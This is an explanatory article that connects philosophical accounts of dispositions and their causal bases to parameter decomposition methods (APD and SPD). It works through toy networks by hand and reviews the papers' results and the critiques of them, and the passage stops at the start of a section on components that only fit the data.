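# Using parameter decomposition to find which weights underlie a behavior

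## Dispositions, their causal bases and a network's weights

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another by a fixed series of arithmetic steps. Most of the steps are multiplications by tables of numbers called weight matrices, whose entries are the network's weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs are close to the desired ones. A trained network behaves in regular ways. For example, a language model, a network that predicts how a text continues, will usually supply a closing bracket when an earlier bracket is still open. Its developers can observe this many times without learning which of its millions or billions of weights are responsible.

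Parameter decomposition is a family of methods for finding which of a network's weights underlie a behavior. These methods split the trained weights into a sum of parts, aiming for a split in which any single input needs only a few of them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such method, developed at the AI safety group Apollo Research, and tested it on toy networks. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a later version to a small language model with 67 million parameters. Both papers describe the goal as finding the network's "mechanisms", and the 2026 paper starts without strong assumptions about what a mechanism is. Philosophers have a related but more developed concept, the causal basis of a disposition, which provides a standard for judging the parts.

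### A glass and what makes it break

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. For example, a fragile glass tends to break when someone knocks it. The knock is the stimulus and the breaking is the manifestation. Many philosophers have found dispositions odd because a glass can be fragile for years without ever breaking. Unlike its size and shape, which we can see, its fragility concerns what would happen if someone knocked it.

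The obvious way to define a disposition is with a conditional, such as "a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if someone knocked it." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) collects apparent counterexamples. A glass packed in foam would survive the knock, yet it still seems fragile. A styrofoam dish that is not fragile might break whenever someone strikes it, because a man within earshot hates the noise and tears the dish apart. Some philosophers defend the conditional by denying that the glass, while wrapped, is disposed to break when struck. David Lewis proposed the most discussed repair in 1997. On his account, a fragile glass has some intrinsic property (one that does not depend on its surroundings) such that, if the glass were knocked and kept the property long enough, the property and the knock would together cause it to break.

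The styrofoam case has a close parallel in software. Suppose a separate script corrects a chatbot's text before anyone sees it. Every bracket will be closed even if the network has no tendency to close brackets, so the behavior alone doesn't show whether the network is the cause.

The property that Lewis's account requires in a glass, the causal basis of its fragility, is presumably something about how its atoms are held together. Discussions of causal bases usually start from a short article by Prior, Pargetter and Jackson (1982), *Three theses about dispositions*. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* quotes their definition of a causal basis as the property, or complex of properties, that together with the stimulus forms the "causally operative sufficient condition" for the manifestation. "Sufficient" means that, given the laws of nature, the property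 and the knock guarantee the break. "Operative" excludes properties that play no causal role. Being blue and having the right atomic structure also guarantees that a glass breaks when knocked, but the color isn't part of the basis because it doesn't help cause the break. If a disposition manifests only some of the time, the basis has to suffice for the relevant chance of the response. This condition suits language models, whose weights fix a probability for each possible next word, after which the word is drawn at random.

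The wrapped glass is a counterexample here too. It has the atomic structure and is knocked, but it does not break, so the structure is not sufficient for breaking. The earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore gives a weaker definition. A property is a basis if, whenever an object with that property receives the stimulus and responds, having the property helps to explain causally why it responded. This definition is safer for single parts of a network, because another part further along may prevent the response, as the foam prevents the glass from breaking.

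### Three theses, and the view they oppose

Prior and colleagues defend three claims: dispositions must have causal bases, dispositions are distinct from those bases, and dispositions themselves cause nothing.

Their argument for the causal thesis assumes determinism, the view that earlier events settle later ones. If someone knocks a glass and it was already settled that the glass would stay whole, then the glass was not fragile. If it was settled that the glass would break, then some earlier condition was sufficient for the breaking, and that condition is the causal basis. Anyone who thinks a glass packed in foam is still fragile will reject the claim that a glass bound to stay whole is not fragile. The argument also has a gap, because the sufficient condition might lie in some other object or in a long chain of earlier events, and not in the glass. It therefore looks inadequate as a proof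 about everything in the world. The thesis hardly needs this argument in the case of a network, because the input, the weights and the recipe for combining them fix the output, and anyone with the files can check that nothing else affects it.

The distinctness thesis rests on the observation that fragile things break for different reasons. The cause may be an irregular atomic structure in one object and weak bonding between molecules in another. If fragility were identical with each of these properties, they would be identical with each other, which they are not. Prior proposes that fragility is a second-order property, the property of having some property that makes a thing break when struck.

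David Armstrong held the opposite view, that a disposition is its causal basis. This view has the advantage of needing only one kind of property, where its rivals need two. He argued that brittleness is by definition whatever property plays a certain causal role, and that investigation shows a particular microstructure plays it. So brittleness is that microstructure, though something else might have played the role instead. Prior and her co-authors argue that this last concession undermines the view. They take "brittleness" and the name of the microstructure to be rigid designators, names that stand for the same property in every possible situation. Saul Kripke had shown that if two such names stand for the same thing, they do so in every possible situation. So if some other microstructure might have made things brittle, brittleness is not identical with the one that does. Stephen Mumford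 later defended a weaker claim, that this glass's fragility is this glass's microstructure, but fragility in general is not any particular microstructure. Prior had already objected that she could not see how an instance of one property could be an instance of another, and the dispute remains unresolved.

If dispositions have bases and are distinct from them, the third thesis seems to follow. Among the glass's own properties, the basis is already enough to explain the break, which leaves no causal role for its fragility. This argument assumes that one event cannot have two sufficient causes operating at once. Jonathan Schaffer denies this, giving the example of a round rock that goes through a window, where either hemisphere alone would have been enough to break it. Jennifer McKitrick surveyed accounts of causal relevance and found no clear reason in the most plausible of them to exclude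 dispositions. "Because it was fragile" also sounds like a fair answer to why the glass broke.

Citing a tendency explains little, though. Molière mocked the explanation that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", and "the model closed the bracket because it tends to close brackets" is not much better. A developer who wants to change the tendency needs to know what in the weights to change. This is true whether the tendency is identical to its causal basis, as Armstrong thought, or a further property that has no effects of its own, so we can look for the basis without settling which view is right.

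Some philosophers hold that there are bare dispositions, which have no basis apart from themselves. Their best case comes from physics. An electron's charge is a tendency to attract some things and repel others, and experiments have found no smaller parts in the electron whose arrangement might explain that tendency. Neil Williams replies that a particle without parts may still have non-dispositional properties, and that physicists mention only dispositions because all they can do with particles is bombard them and see what happens. In *Must Dispositions Have a Basis?*, Hoffman argues that a physical object necessarily has its dispositions in virtue of intrinsic characteristics, which include essential properties as well as arrangements of parts. He also discusses J. L. Mackie's case of two glasses that are alike in every intrinsic feature, though only one of them breaks. Hoffman answers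 that anyone who thinks this possible must allow laws of nature that hold for one particular glass, and that under such a law the glass still breaks in virtue of its intrinsic features. Neither example has a counterpart in networks, because a network has many parts, and two copies with the same weights, running the same arithmetic on the same input, give the same output.

### Five features in two dimensions

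A network small enough to work out by hand makes the rest easier to follow. Elhage and colleagues devised this type in 2022, and Braun and colleagues used it as their first test case. Its whole computation is

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The input x is a list of five numbers between 0 and 1. Each stands for a feature, a property the input can have to a greater or lesser degree. W is a weight matrix with two rows and five columns, and multiplying x by it reduces the five numbers to two. Multiplying by Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns swapped, turns the two numbers back into five. The bias b is a list of five constants, one added to each of these numbers. ReLU then replaces any negative number with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The network is trained to reproduce x as closely as it can after reducing it to two numbers.

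Each column of W is a direction in the two-dimensional middle layer and stands there for one feature. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, so five features have to overlap. This is superposition: a network represents (or computes with) more features than it has dimensions or neurons, and the features share weights. The small unwanted effect that they then have on one another is interference. When few features are on at once, training often arranges the columns as a regular polygon. Let the five columns be arrows of length 1, spaced 72° apart like spokes, and let every bias be −0.309. The overlap between two arrows is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.309 for neighbours and −0.809 for the arrows further round. With feature 1 at 1 and the others at 0, the arithmetic goes like this:

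| Position | WᵀWx | After the bias | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.691 | 0.691 |
| 2 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.809 | −1.118 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.809 | −1.118 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 |

The bias is just large enough to cancel the interference at positions 2 and 5, but it also makes the network return 0.691 where it should return 1.

So this network has a disposition. The stimulus is an input in which only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, and the manifestation is an output whose first entry is 0.691 and whose other entries are 0. By symmetry, the network has four more dispositions of the same kind. What is the causal basis of the disposition for feature 1?

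"All the weights" is a correct answer, but it doesn't distinguish this disposition from the other four, or from anything else the network does on any input. In every case the weights, together with the input, suffice for the output and bring it about. Similarly, "how the glass is made" explains a glass's fragility, its transparency and its ring alike. Bushnaq and colleagues meet the same problem in engineering a decomposition. If the parts didn't have to be simple, one could call the whole model a single part and the decomposition finished.

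This answer is still incomplete, because what the ten entries of W bring about depends on the formula they appear in. Without the ReLU, the same weights give 0.691, 0, −1.118, −1.118, 0 on the same input, which is a different response and hence a different disposition. Lewis similarly restricted his claim that intrinsic duplicates have the same dispositions to duplicates "subject to the same laws of nature". In a world with other laws, a duplicate of the glass might bend and spring back. A network's architecture, the fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and ReLUs, plays the role of the laws, so weights are a causal basis for a disposition only within a given architecture.

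What one part of the weights does also depends on the other parts. Sydney Shoemaker pointed out that his key could lose its power to open his front door, without itself changing, if someone replaced the lock. Similarly, if the columns of W stay the same but the five biases change from −0.309 to 0, feature 1 produces 1, 0.309, 0, 0, 0.309, so the outputs for its two neighbours are no longer 0.

The example also supports the distinctness thesis, at least for kinds of disposition, by showing that two networks can share a disposition but have different bases for it. Rotating all five arrows by the same angle changes the weights but not WᵀW, so the network responds to every input exactly as before. The disposition doesn't depend on the 72° spacing that the rotation preserves, either. If the middle layer has five dimensions and each feature has its own axis, there is no 72° spacing and no superposition,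 but with the same biases, setting feature 1 to 1 still produces 0.691 and four zeros.

### Taking the matrix apart

A matrix has rank one if it is the product of a column and a row, which mathematicians call an outer product. It does one simple thing: it measures how much of the input lies along one direction (given by the row) and writes that amount along another (given by the column). W is a sum of five such matrices. If w₁ is the first column of W, and e₁ is the list 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, then

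Z₁ = w₁e₁ᵀ

is the matrix with w₁ in its first column and zeros everywhere else. It reads feature 1 and writes the arrow w₁. Z₂ to Z₅ do the same for the other features, and the five add up to W exactly. Strictly speaking, the piece for feature 1 should include the first bias as well. Braun and colleagues note this and then, for simplicity, leave the biases whole, as one part that is active on every input.

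Ablating a part means removing it from the weights, wholly or partly, to see whether the output changes. We keep feature 1 at 1 and multiply each other column j by its own mask mⱼ, a number between 0 and 1. Position 1 does not involve those columns, so it stays at 0.691. At positions 2 and 5, the value before the bias goes from 0.309 to 0.309 × mⱼ. This is at most 0.309, and the bias takes it to zero or below. At positions 3 and 4, the value is −0.809 × mⱼ, which is never positive. The ReLU turns all four values into zeros, so the output is still 0.691, 0, 0, 0, 0 for any combination of the four masks.

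By contrast, multiplying column 1 by m makes the first output m² − 0.309. The m is squared because W occurs twice in the formula. The response shrinks as m falls and disappears once m drops below about 0.56.

The other four columns, 2 to 5, have no effect here for two reasons. On the way into the middle layer, they read features that are zero, so they pass nothing on. On the way out, they produce numbers, but the ReLU then sets these to zero. Bushnaq and colleagues list both as ways in which weights in real networks have no effect on a given input.

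### What a more specific answer has to satisfy

Z₁ looks like the right answer for feature 1. In a large network nobody will have drawn the arrows beforehand, so it helps to know what makes an answer right. Four conditions follow from the idea of a basis, and each rules out an answer that would otherwise look acceptable.

A basis has to be a real part of the network, just as the basis of fragility is in the glass itself. The rule "if feature 1 is at 1, print 0.691 and four zeros" predicts this response perfectly but isn't part of the network. A transcoder is a subtler case. It is a substitute function that researchers fit to the numbers passing from one layer to the next, and it is easier to read than the layer itself. Bushnaq and colleagues object that such functions have a different mathematical form from the network, which makes it hard to say how they relate to the weights that do the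 computing. Parameter decomposition avoids this problem by working in parameter space, where all of a network's weights together form a single vector. Each proposed part, or component, is another vector in the same space, and the components have to sum to the network's actual weights. This requirement is called parameter faithfulness. It is easy to meet on its own, because any handful of vectors will sum to the weights once the missing remainder is added as another component.

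The part must also be operative on the inputs in question, which ablation can test. When only feature 1 is active, ablating Z₁ removes the response, but ablating Z₃ has no effect, even though Z₃ is also part of the network.

The part should be idle on other inputs. This requirement excludes the whole of W, as well as less obvious candidates. Singular value decomposition, the textbook way of splitting a matrix into rank-one pieces, yields at most as many pieces as the matrix has rank, which here is two. One such split separates the horizontal coordinates of the arrows from the vertical ones. If w₁ points along the horizontal axis, the horizontal piece is sufficient for feature 1 and the vertical piece does nothing. But if feature 2 is switched on instead, removing the horizontal piece changes the output from 0, 0.691, 0, 0, 0 to 0, 0.595, 0.250, 0, 0. The horizontal piece is in use for all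 five features, so it is no more specific to feature 1 than W is. Braun and colleagues observe that methods of this kind could not find the five columns even in principle.

Requiring the weights behind a behavior to be inactive on every other input would be too strict, because one causal basis may well underlie several dispositions. The structure of a glass, for example, may underlie both its breaking and its ringing. The columns in the five-feature network happen to meet this requirement when only one feature is on at a time.

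Finally, the part must not be made up to fit the data. Suppose someone adds two pieces to the list: R = w₃e₁ᵀ, which reads feature 1 and writes the arrow for feature 3, and its negative, −R. The seven pieces still sum to W. Removing R and −R together changes no output on any input, so a test that removes all the supposedly unneeded pieces at once will not detect the problem. Yet the network contains no connection from feature 1 to the arrow for feature 3, so the pair is an invention of whoever wrote the list. Removing −R alone reveals this, because the output with feature 1 at 1 becomes 0.073, 0.309, 0, 0, 0.

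Bushnaq and colleagues address this by requiring that ablating unimportant parts, in any combination and by any amount, preserve the output. They call this mechanistic faithfulness. Under this rule, R and −R both count as important whenever feature 1 is on, because removing only one of them disrupts the output. The seven-piece list then needs three pieces to account for a response that the five-piece list explains with one, so a method that prefers fewer important pieces will drop R and −R.

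All of this assumes that some parts of the network are idle some of the time. Bushnaq and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. If a network used all of its mechanisms equally on every input, it would have no separable functional units, and the most specific true answer to which weights underlie a behavior would be "all the weights". The researchers regard components with the required properties as strong candidates for a network's real mechanisms, but add in a footnote that this requires first accepting the philosophical claim that non-toy networks have such mechanisms.

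## Splitting the weights by attribution and by random ablation

We could write down the five columns of the small network because we already knew what each one was for. In a network that nobody understands, a computer has to search for the split, and someone has to specify where to search and what counts as a good result. Braun and colleagues search among the weights because gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes nothing else. Whatever the network has learned must therefore be somewhere in that long vector of weights.

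### Why not neurons or activations

A neuron is one unit of a layer. It adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and passes the sum through a function such as ReLU. A neuron-by-neuron description of a network would be accurate but much too long. It would also obscure how the network is organised, because one neuron often takes part in several unrelated computations, and one computation often uses many neurons. In an example from Braun and colleagues, a network has a single mechanism for the fact that the sky is blue. The weights involved may belong to neurons in several layers, but together they form one vector in parameter space. Changing the weights along this vector changes the output when the network uses the fact, but otherwise the vector could be removed without affecting the output.

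Most interpretability researchers have instead studied activations, the numbers that pass between layers while the network runs. Their most popular method, sparse dictionary learning, finds a long list of directions (patterns of numbers across neurons) such that adding up a few of them approximates the activations on any given input. But activations are what a network's mechanisms produce, and we can't immediately identify from these directions which weights produced them.

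The list also depends on the length the researcher chooses, and longer lists give finer directions. Even if a layer only multiplies its input by a matrix, a dictionary trained to imitate it can still be refined indefinitely. Braun and colleagues argue that components avoid this problem because they must add up to the layer's actual weights, which rules out endless extra entries.

They also propose defining a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. By this definition, a network with one mechanism for cats and another for cars has no "cat or car" feature unless it also has a separate mechanism for that combination. In terms of dispositions, the feature is the stimulus and the mechanism is the basis of the response.

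Singular value decomposition works on weights, but it yields too few pieces, as the five-feature network showed. Its pieces must all write along directions at right angles to one another, and a plane can hold only two such directions. Braun and colleagues also studied a network that stores 40 features in 10 dimensions, where the method can yield at most 10 pieces even though there are 40 columns to find. A better method has to allow pieces whose directions aren't at right angles. But then there are infinitely many ways to split the same matrix, so we need a way to choose among them.

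### Three criteria

Braun and colleagues ask for three properties:

- **Faithfulness:** the components sum to the weights of the original network.
- **Minimality:** as few components as possible are needed to reproduce the network's output on any one input.
- **Simplicity:** each component uses as little machinery as possible, which means few layers and matrices of low rank.

Without simplicity as an aim, minimality would favour the trivial answer of treating the whole network as a single component. If simplicity were the only aim, we could cut the network into tiny pieces, but each input would then need a great many of them.

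The criteria come from the minimum description length principle, which says that the best description of data is the shortest one. Suppose a network has 1,024 components, and we want to record how much each one mattered on a certain input, using 8 bits per value. The full list takes 8,192 bits. If only five components mattered, we can record just the index and value of each of those five. An index takes 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so the record takes 5 × (10 + 8) = 90 bits. A complicated component takes more bits to describe than a simple one, so the rank of the components matters as well as their number.

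### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

Braun and colleagues built attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) on these criteria. APD starts with a chosen number of components, each as long as the network's entire weight vector, and adjusts them over many training steps. The original network, called the target, stays fixed. Each step evaluates three losses, numbers that measure how far the components are from meeting each criterion.

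The faithfulness loss compares the sum of the components with the target's weights. If θ* is the target's weight vector and P_c is component number c, then

faithfulness loss = mean of (θ* − Σ_c P_c)²,

where the mean is over all the weights.

Minimality takes two stages. The first estimates how much each component matters on the current input. Measuring this exactly would mean running the network once for every possible combination of removed components, which is far too expensive. APD uses gradients instead, that is, the rates at which the outputs change as each weight changes. The attribution of component c on input x is

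A_c(x) = √( (1/d) Σ_o ( Σ_i (∂f_o/∂θ_i) P_c,i )² ).

Here f_o is output number o, d is the number of outputs, θ_i is one weight, and P_c,i is the component's share of that weight. The inner sum estimates how much output o would change if we removed the component. The formula then squares these estimates, averages them, and takes the square root.

In the five-feature network, suppose the components are the five columns and only feature 1 is on, at 1. Enlarging Z₁ by a fraction t makes the first output (1 + t)² − 0.309, which rises at a rate of 2 when t is zero. The other outputs have a rate of change of 0 there, under the usual convention that a ReLU has slope 0 at exactly 0. So A₁ is √(4/5), or about 0.894, and the other four attributions are 0.

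In the second stage, APD keeps only the k components with the highest attributions, adds them together and runs the network again with this sum in place of the full weights. If κ(x) is the sum,

minimality loss = D( f(x, θ*), f(x, κ(x)) ),

where D measures the difference between two outputs. With k = 1 in our example, the second run uses Z₁ alone, plus the biases, and produces 0.691 and four zeros. This is exactly the target's output, so the loss is zero. On a real run the components start out wrong, and reducing this loss trains the chosen ones to reproduce the target's behavior. Braun and colleagues sometimes train the second run to match activations inside the network as well, because the components might otherwise arrive at the right output by a different computation.

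The number k can vary between inputs because only the total for each batch of inputs processed together is fixed. An input with three active features can therefore use more components than an input with one.

The simplicity loss discourages high rank. Training works by small adjustments, but a matrix's rank changes only in jumps, so APD instead penalises singular values, the sizes of the pieces that singular value decomposition would produce. The loss adds up |λ|^p for every singular value λ of every matrix in the active components, with p between 0 and 1. With p at 0.5, Z₁ has a penalty of 1, because its only singular value is 1. W has two singular values, both 1.58, which give a penalty of 2.51. Using all of W whenever a single feature is on therefore adds about two and a half times the penalty of using only the column for that feature.

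### Random ablation instead of attribution

APD needed extensive tuning even on toy networks, and Braun and colleagues describe it as suitable only for these. Five months later, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) presented a replacement, SPD, which keeps APD's aim and faithfulness loss but changes almost everything else.

One change is to the size of the pieces. Every APD component is as large as the target, so a network with 100,000 weights and 130 components needs 13 million numbers. SPD splits each weight matrix W into rank-one subcomponents,

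W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ,

where V_c is the direction that subcomponent c reads from and U_c is the one it writes to. If the 100,000 weights form two matrices of 50 by 1,000, a subcomponent of either takes only 1,050 numbers, and 100 for each matrix take 210,000 in all. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so superposition is no obstacle. The saving has a price, because a subcomponent belongs to a single matrix, and anything larger has to be assembled from several subcomponents afterwards. Even so, cheaper pieces are a large part of why these methods could leave toy networks behind. A survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), puts the largest networks decomposed so far at about 10⁸ parameters.

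APD users also have to choose k, which means guessing how many components an input needs before knowing what the components are. The results were very sensitive to this choice. SPD drops k and gives each subcomponent its own causal importance, g, a number between 0 and 1 that can differ from input to input. If g is 0, we could ablate the subcomponent completely without changing the output, and if g is 1, we could not ablate it at all. Each subcomponent has a very small network that learns to predict g from how strongly the subcomponent's reading direction is present in the current activations.

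SPD then tests these predictions by ablation. For each subcomponent it draws a random number r between 0 and 1 and computes the mask

m = g + (1 − g) r.

The mask is therefore equally likely to fall anywhere between g and 1. A subcomponent with g = 0 may lose any fraction of its weight, one with g = 0.95 may lose up to 5 percent, and one with g = 1 loses nothing. SPD multiplies every subcomponent by its mask, runs the network with the resulting weights W′ and compares the output with the target's:

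reconstruction loss = D( f(x, W′), f(x, W) ).

Ideally, the output would stay the same under every combination of masks within these ranges. There are infinitely many combinations, so each training step samples one at random. A single run with every piece masked gives a noisy signal, so SPD adds a layerwise version of the loss, which masks only one layer at a time.

So far the small networks could win by predicting g = 1 for everything, since then nothing is ever ablated. The last loss prevents this by charging for importance:

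importance loss = Σ |g|^p,

summed over all subcomponents. The full objective is

faithfulness + β₁ × reconstruction + β₂ × layerwise reconstruction + β₃ × importance,

where β₁, β₂ and β₃ set how much each term counts.

The five-feature network shows how the importance penalty and reconstruction error balance. With feature 1 on, g should be 0 for columns 2 to 5, because masking them doesn't change the output. For column 1, a mask of m changes the first output to m² − 0.309, so if g₁ were 0.8, that output could fall as low as 0.331. With the settings Bushnaq and colleagues used for their own five-feature network, β₃ = 0.003 and p = 1, lowering g₁ from 1 to 0.8 would reduce the importance penalty by 0.0006 but add about 0.009 to the reconstruction error. The best value of g₁ in this example is about 0.994. Splitting Z₁ into two halves doesn't help either. Removing either half would make the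 output wrong, so both would need an importance near 1, and the penalty would double.

This procedure also removes the need for attributions, which can be badly wrong because they use gradients, which describe tiny changes, to predict the effect of ablation, which is a large change. In the example above, the gradient predicts that removing Z₁ will lower the first output by 2, but that output is only 0.691. The error was harmless because Z₁ still ranked first. A more serious error can happen in language models, which use a function called softmax to turn scores into shares of attention. If two words have scores of 10 and 0, the first gets 99.995 percent of the attention. Small changes in its score barely affect that share, so the gradient predicts that removing the score will lower the share by about 0.05 percentage points, when it actually falls to 50 percent. APD could therefore leave out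 a component responsible for that score, and the minimality loss would not correct the omitted component on that step. In SPD, nearly every subcomponent has some weight in nearly every run, so training can correct a subcomponent that the small network has wrongly marked as unimportant.

The last problem SPD fixes is shrinkage. APD's simplicity loss penalizes the size of the singular values, so a component with the right direction can still lower this loss by being slightly too small. The sum then falls short of the target's weights unless other components make up the difference. SPD has no simplicity loss, because rank-one pieces are already as simple as a matrix can be. Its importance loss penalizes how much a piece is predicted to be needed, regardless of the piece's size. The importance values may shrink, as in the example, but a value of 0.994 only allows a slight ablation and does not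 change the weights.

Causal importance is close to what we want from a causal basis, but a subcomponent can have high causal importance without being indispensable. Suppose that either of two subcomponents could produce a response alone, just as either half of Schaffer's rock would have broken the window. If both had an importance of 0, the masks could remove both at once and the response would disappear, so at least one must have a high value. The importance loss is lower if only one does. But if we removed that one and kept the other, the response would still occur. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, since researchers have observed language models compensating for missing parts. SPD therefore looks for a set of subcomponents sufficient for the output, and Prior and her co-authors also require a basis to be sufficient. When any of several subcomponents could produce the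 response, which one is assigned high importance may be arbitrary.

If only a rare combination of ablations does damage, random masks may hardly ever include it, so Bushnaq and colleagues added deliberately chosen, adversarial ablations in 2026.

### Recovering features from superposition

Researchers first tried both methods on toy networks whose parts they believed they knew. In the type of network described in the previous section, the correct decomposition has one column of W for each feature. The papers report two measures. The direction match is the average cosine of the angle between each column of W and the most similar component column, so 1 is perfect. The size ratio is the length of that component column divided by the length of the true one.

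| Network | Direction match, APD | Direction match, SPD | Size ratio, APD | Size ratio, SPD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.893 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.935 | 1.010 |

Both methods find the right directions without labels identifying the features. SPD also had to find the number of directions. On the smaller network, it started with 20 subcomponents, and 15 of them ended up with negligible size, leaving five.

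APD's size ratios matter because its components sum to W. When the best component for a feature has only 89 percent of the column, the rest must be in other components, and treating that one component as the whole basis of the response would leave out a good deal. In our hand-worked network, a first column at 0.893 of its proper length would give a first output of 0.488 instead of 0.691. Braun and colleagues suspect that the shortfall is partly due to interference, in which each component picks up a little of the other features' columns, which helps reproduce the noise in the target's output.

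APD was also fragile on the smaller network, where five vectors share a plane. Braun and colleagues normally compute attributions on the target network, but here APD worked only after they computed them on the network built from the components. This change did not help elsewhere. SPD needed less tuning and gave the same result from different random starting points.

### A hundred functions and fifty neurons

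Storing features is easier than computing with them. To test computation, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 100 inputs to return

yᵢ = xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ)

for each input xᵢ, a number between −1 and 1 that is usually zero. Each input has its own fixed random direction in a space of 1,000 dimensions. A layer of 50 neurons reads from this space and adds its result back to what is already there, and the outputs are then read off along the same 100 directions. The xᵢ term travels through without help from the layer, by what is known as a residual connection. The layer only has to supply the ReLUs, but it has to supply 100 of them with 50 neurons.

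The trained network appears to use several neurons for every function, with each neuron contributing to several functions. It gets a lower error than the obvious solution, which gives one neuron to each of 50 functions and ignores the other functions. Braun and colleagues called the task "compressed computation" instead of using the established term, "computation in superposition", because they suspected that the network might be doing something slightly different.

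They gave APD 130 components, expecting some to fall out of use during training. APD found a component for each of the 100 functions. To check a component, they calculated each neuron's contribution to the function by multiplying how strongly the input feeds into the neuron by how strongly the neuron affects the matching output. Each function's component used the same neurons as the target did. The component's contributions were again somewhat too small, in part because k sometimes required more active components than the batch had active inputs, which split one function across several components.

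Their most direct test removes half the components at random. They set input 42 to 1 and everything else to 0, then ran the network 10,000 times with a different half missing each time. In some runs they protected the component for input 42, and in the others they always removed it. The output kept nearly its usual shape when that component was present, whichever others were missing, but was badly disrupted when it was absent. Both kinds of run lose the same number of components, so the amount of damage cannot explain the difference. These results support reasonably well the first two of our conditions for a more specific basis, being a real part of the network and being operative, as well as the condition of being idle on other inputs.

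Repeating the test across the usual training inputs gave the same pattern on average, but the errors formed two clusters instead of one because some components had a secondary function. Removing one of these components did little harm unless the input for its secondary function was on. So removing a component can have little effect on the response to one input even if the component is partly responsible for the response to another.

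SPD gave a cleaner result. In the matrix that leads into the neurons, it found 100 subcomponents, one for each function, whose contributions matched the target's closely and showed less shrinkage. With a single input at 0.75, only the matching subcomponent was important, and the secondary jobs were gone. However, Bushnaq and colleagues started with exactly 100 subcomponents for this matrix, so SPD had to find the right ones but didn't have to work out how many were needed. The two methods gave different results for the matrix that leads out of the neurons.

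They also showed that if β₃, the weight on importance, is too small, several subcomponents become important for the same input. If it is too large, importance values sink well below 1 and the reconstruction gets worse. The results are less sensitive to β₃ than to k, but someone still has to choose it. For networks whose parts are unknown, they suggest checking that the masked network performs almost as well as the target and that at least some importance values reach 1 on most inputs. They also suggest checking whether the decomposition recovers a known mechanism, such as the one for each word in a language model's vocabulary.

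### Functions that span several layers

The causal basis of a behavior can span several layers. Braun and colleagues therefore divided the 50 neurons between two layers of 25 and trained the network on the same task. The network learned to compute single functions with neurons from both layers. Because an APD component covers the whole network, one component can capture such a function directly, and most of the time one did. But the result was less clean than with one layer, and more components handled two functions.

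SPD also found a set of 100 parts here, each computing one function with neurons in both layers. This time it started with 400 subcomponents per matrix, far more than it needed. The contributions were slightly larger than the target's, for reasons Bushnaq and colleagues do not understand. In a network with 102 functions and 51 neurons split evenly across three layers, a depth at which APD had struggled, SPD found 102 parts that matched the target closely.

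The successes on the deeper networks depended on the random starting point. Since each of SPD's pieces belongs to one matrix, the researchers also had to combine pieces from different layers to get all the weights that carry out a function. This was easy because they knew which function each piece should serve.

### Whether the network computes in superposition

The 100-function network may not be the test of computation that it was meant to be. The objection comes from Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, who first published it in 2025. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions are nearly at right angles but not exactly. Two of them typically overlap by about 0.03, so each output picks up a little of every other active input through the residual connection. The desired output contains no such leakage, so training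 also rewards the layer for cancelling it. Bhagat and colleagues showed that this amounts to training the layer on a different target,

ReLU(x) + Mx,

where M is a matrix that mixes the inputs.

This extra task accounts for the network's advantage. Ignoring half the functions gives an average squared error of 1/12, or about 0.083, per active input, while the trained network's error is about 0.06. The advantage shrank when Bhagat and colleagues made M smaller and vanished when they removed it. To test whether the mixing merely helped training find a good solution, they also took a network trained with the mixing and continued its training without it. The error immediately rose to the level of the obvious solution or above. The neurons' directions also lie mostly among the 50 input patterns that M amplifies most, which are those with its largest eigenvalues. Bhagat and colleagues have not worked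 out the whole mechanism, and a solution they built from M alone did not match the trained network, hence the "probably" in their title.

Much of the evidence for parameter decomposition still holds despite this, because the half-ablation test doesn't depend on the network computing its 100 functions well. The network responds to input 42, removing one component disrupts the response, and removing unrelated ones mostly doesn't. This is evidence about what underlies a disposition the network actually has, even if that disposition falls short of what the training task required.

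However, finding 100 pieces in the input matrix does not show that SPD can separate functions that really share neurons. Any matrix that receives a sparse mixture of 100 separate inputs can be written as 100 pieces, one for each input, and each piece has no effect when its input is absent. This would be true even of a random matrix that computed nothing useful. Finding the 100 directions in a 1,000-dimensional space without being given them is still an achievement. The five-feature network is a better test because its columns are also used to produce the output, where only their spacing and the trained biases keep the unused columns from having an effect.

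Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) present a better test of computation in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. They dropped the residual connection and trained the network on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. This penalizes large errors more heavily, so the network no longer does best by ignoring half the functions. Their network handles all 100 about equally well, and the solution that ignores half has a loss roughly 28 times as high. Each input switches on its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 inputs. When they moved one input's activations onto another input's equally sized set of neurons, the second input's output was always the strongest. In July 2026 they said they would use this network to test APD and SPD. Those methods would have to find one part for each function,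 even though each neuron serves about eleven functions.

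## Ruling out components that merely fit the data

In a toy network, researchers can compare the components they find with a known answer. In a language model, they can check that the components add up to the weights and reproduce the outputs, but components can pass both checks without describing how the network works. Bushnaq and colleagues give an extreme example. It has one component for each input in the data, which produces the network's output on that input and is labeled important only on that input. A final component equals the network's weights minus all the other components and is labeled important on no input.

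The components now sum exactly to the weights, and each input needs only one of them. But someone could construct them without examining how the network computes its outputs. They amount to a lookup table of inputs and outputs, and the last component is what remains after subtracting the others from the weights.

### One component per input

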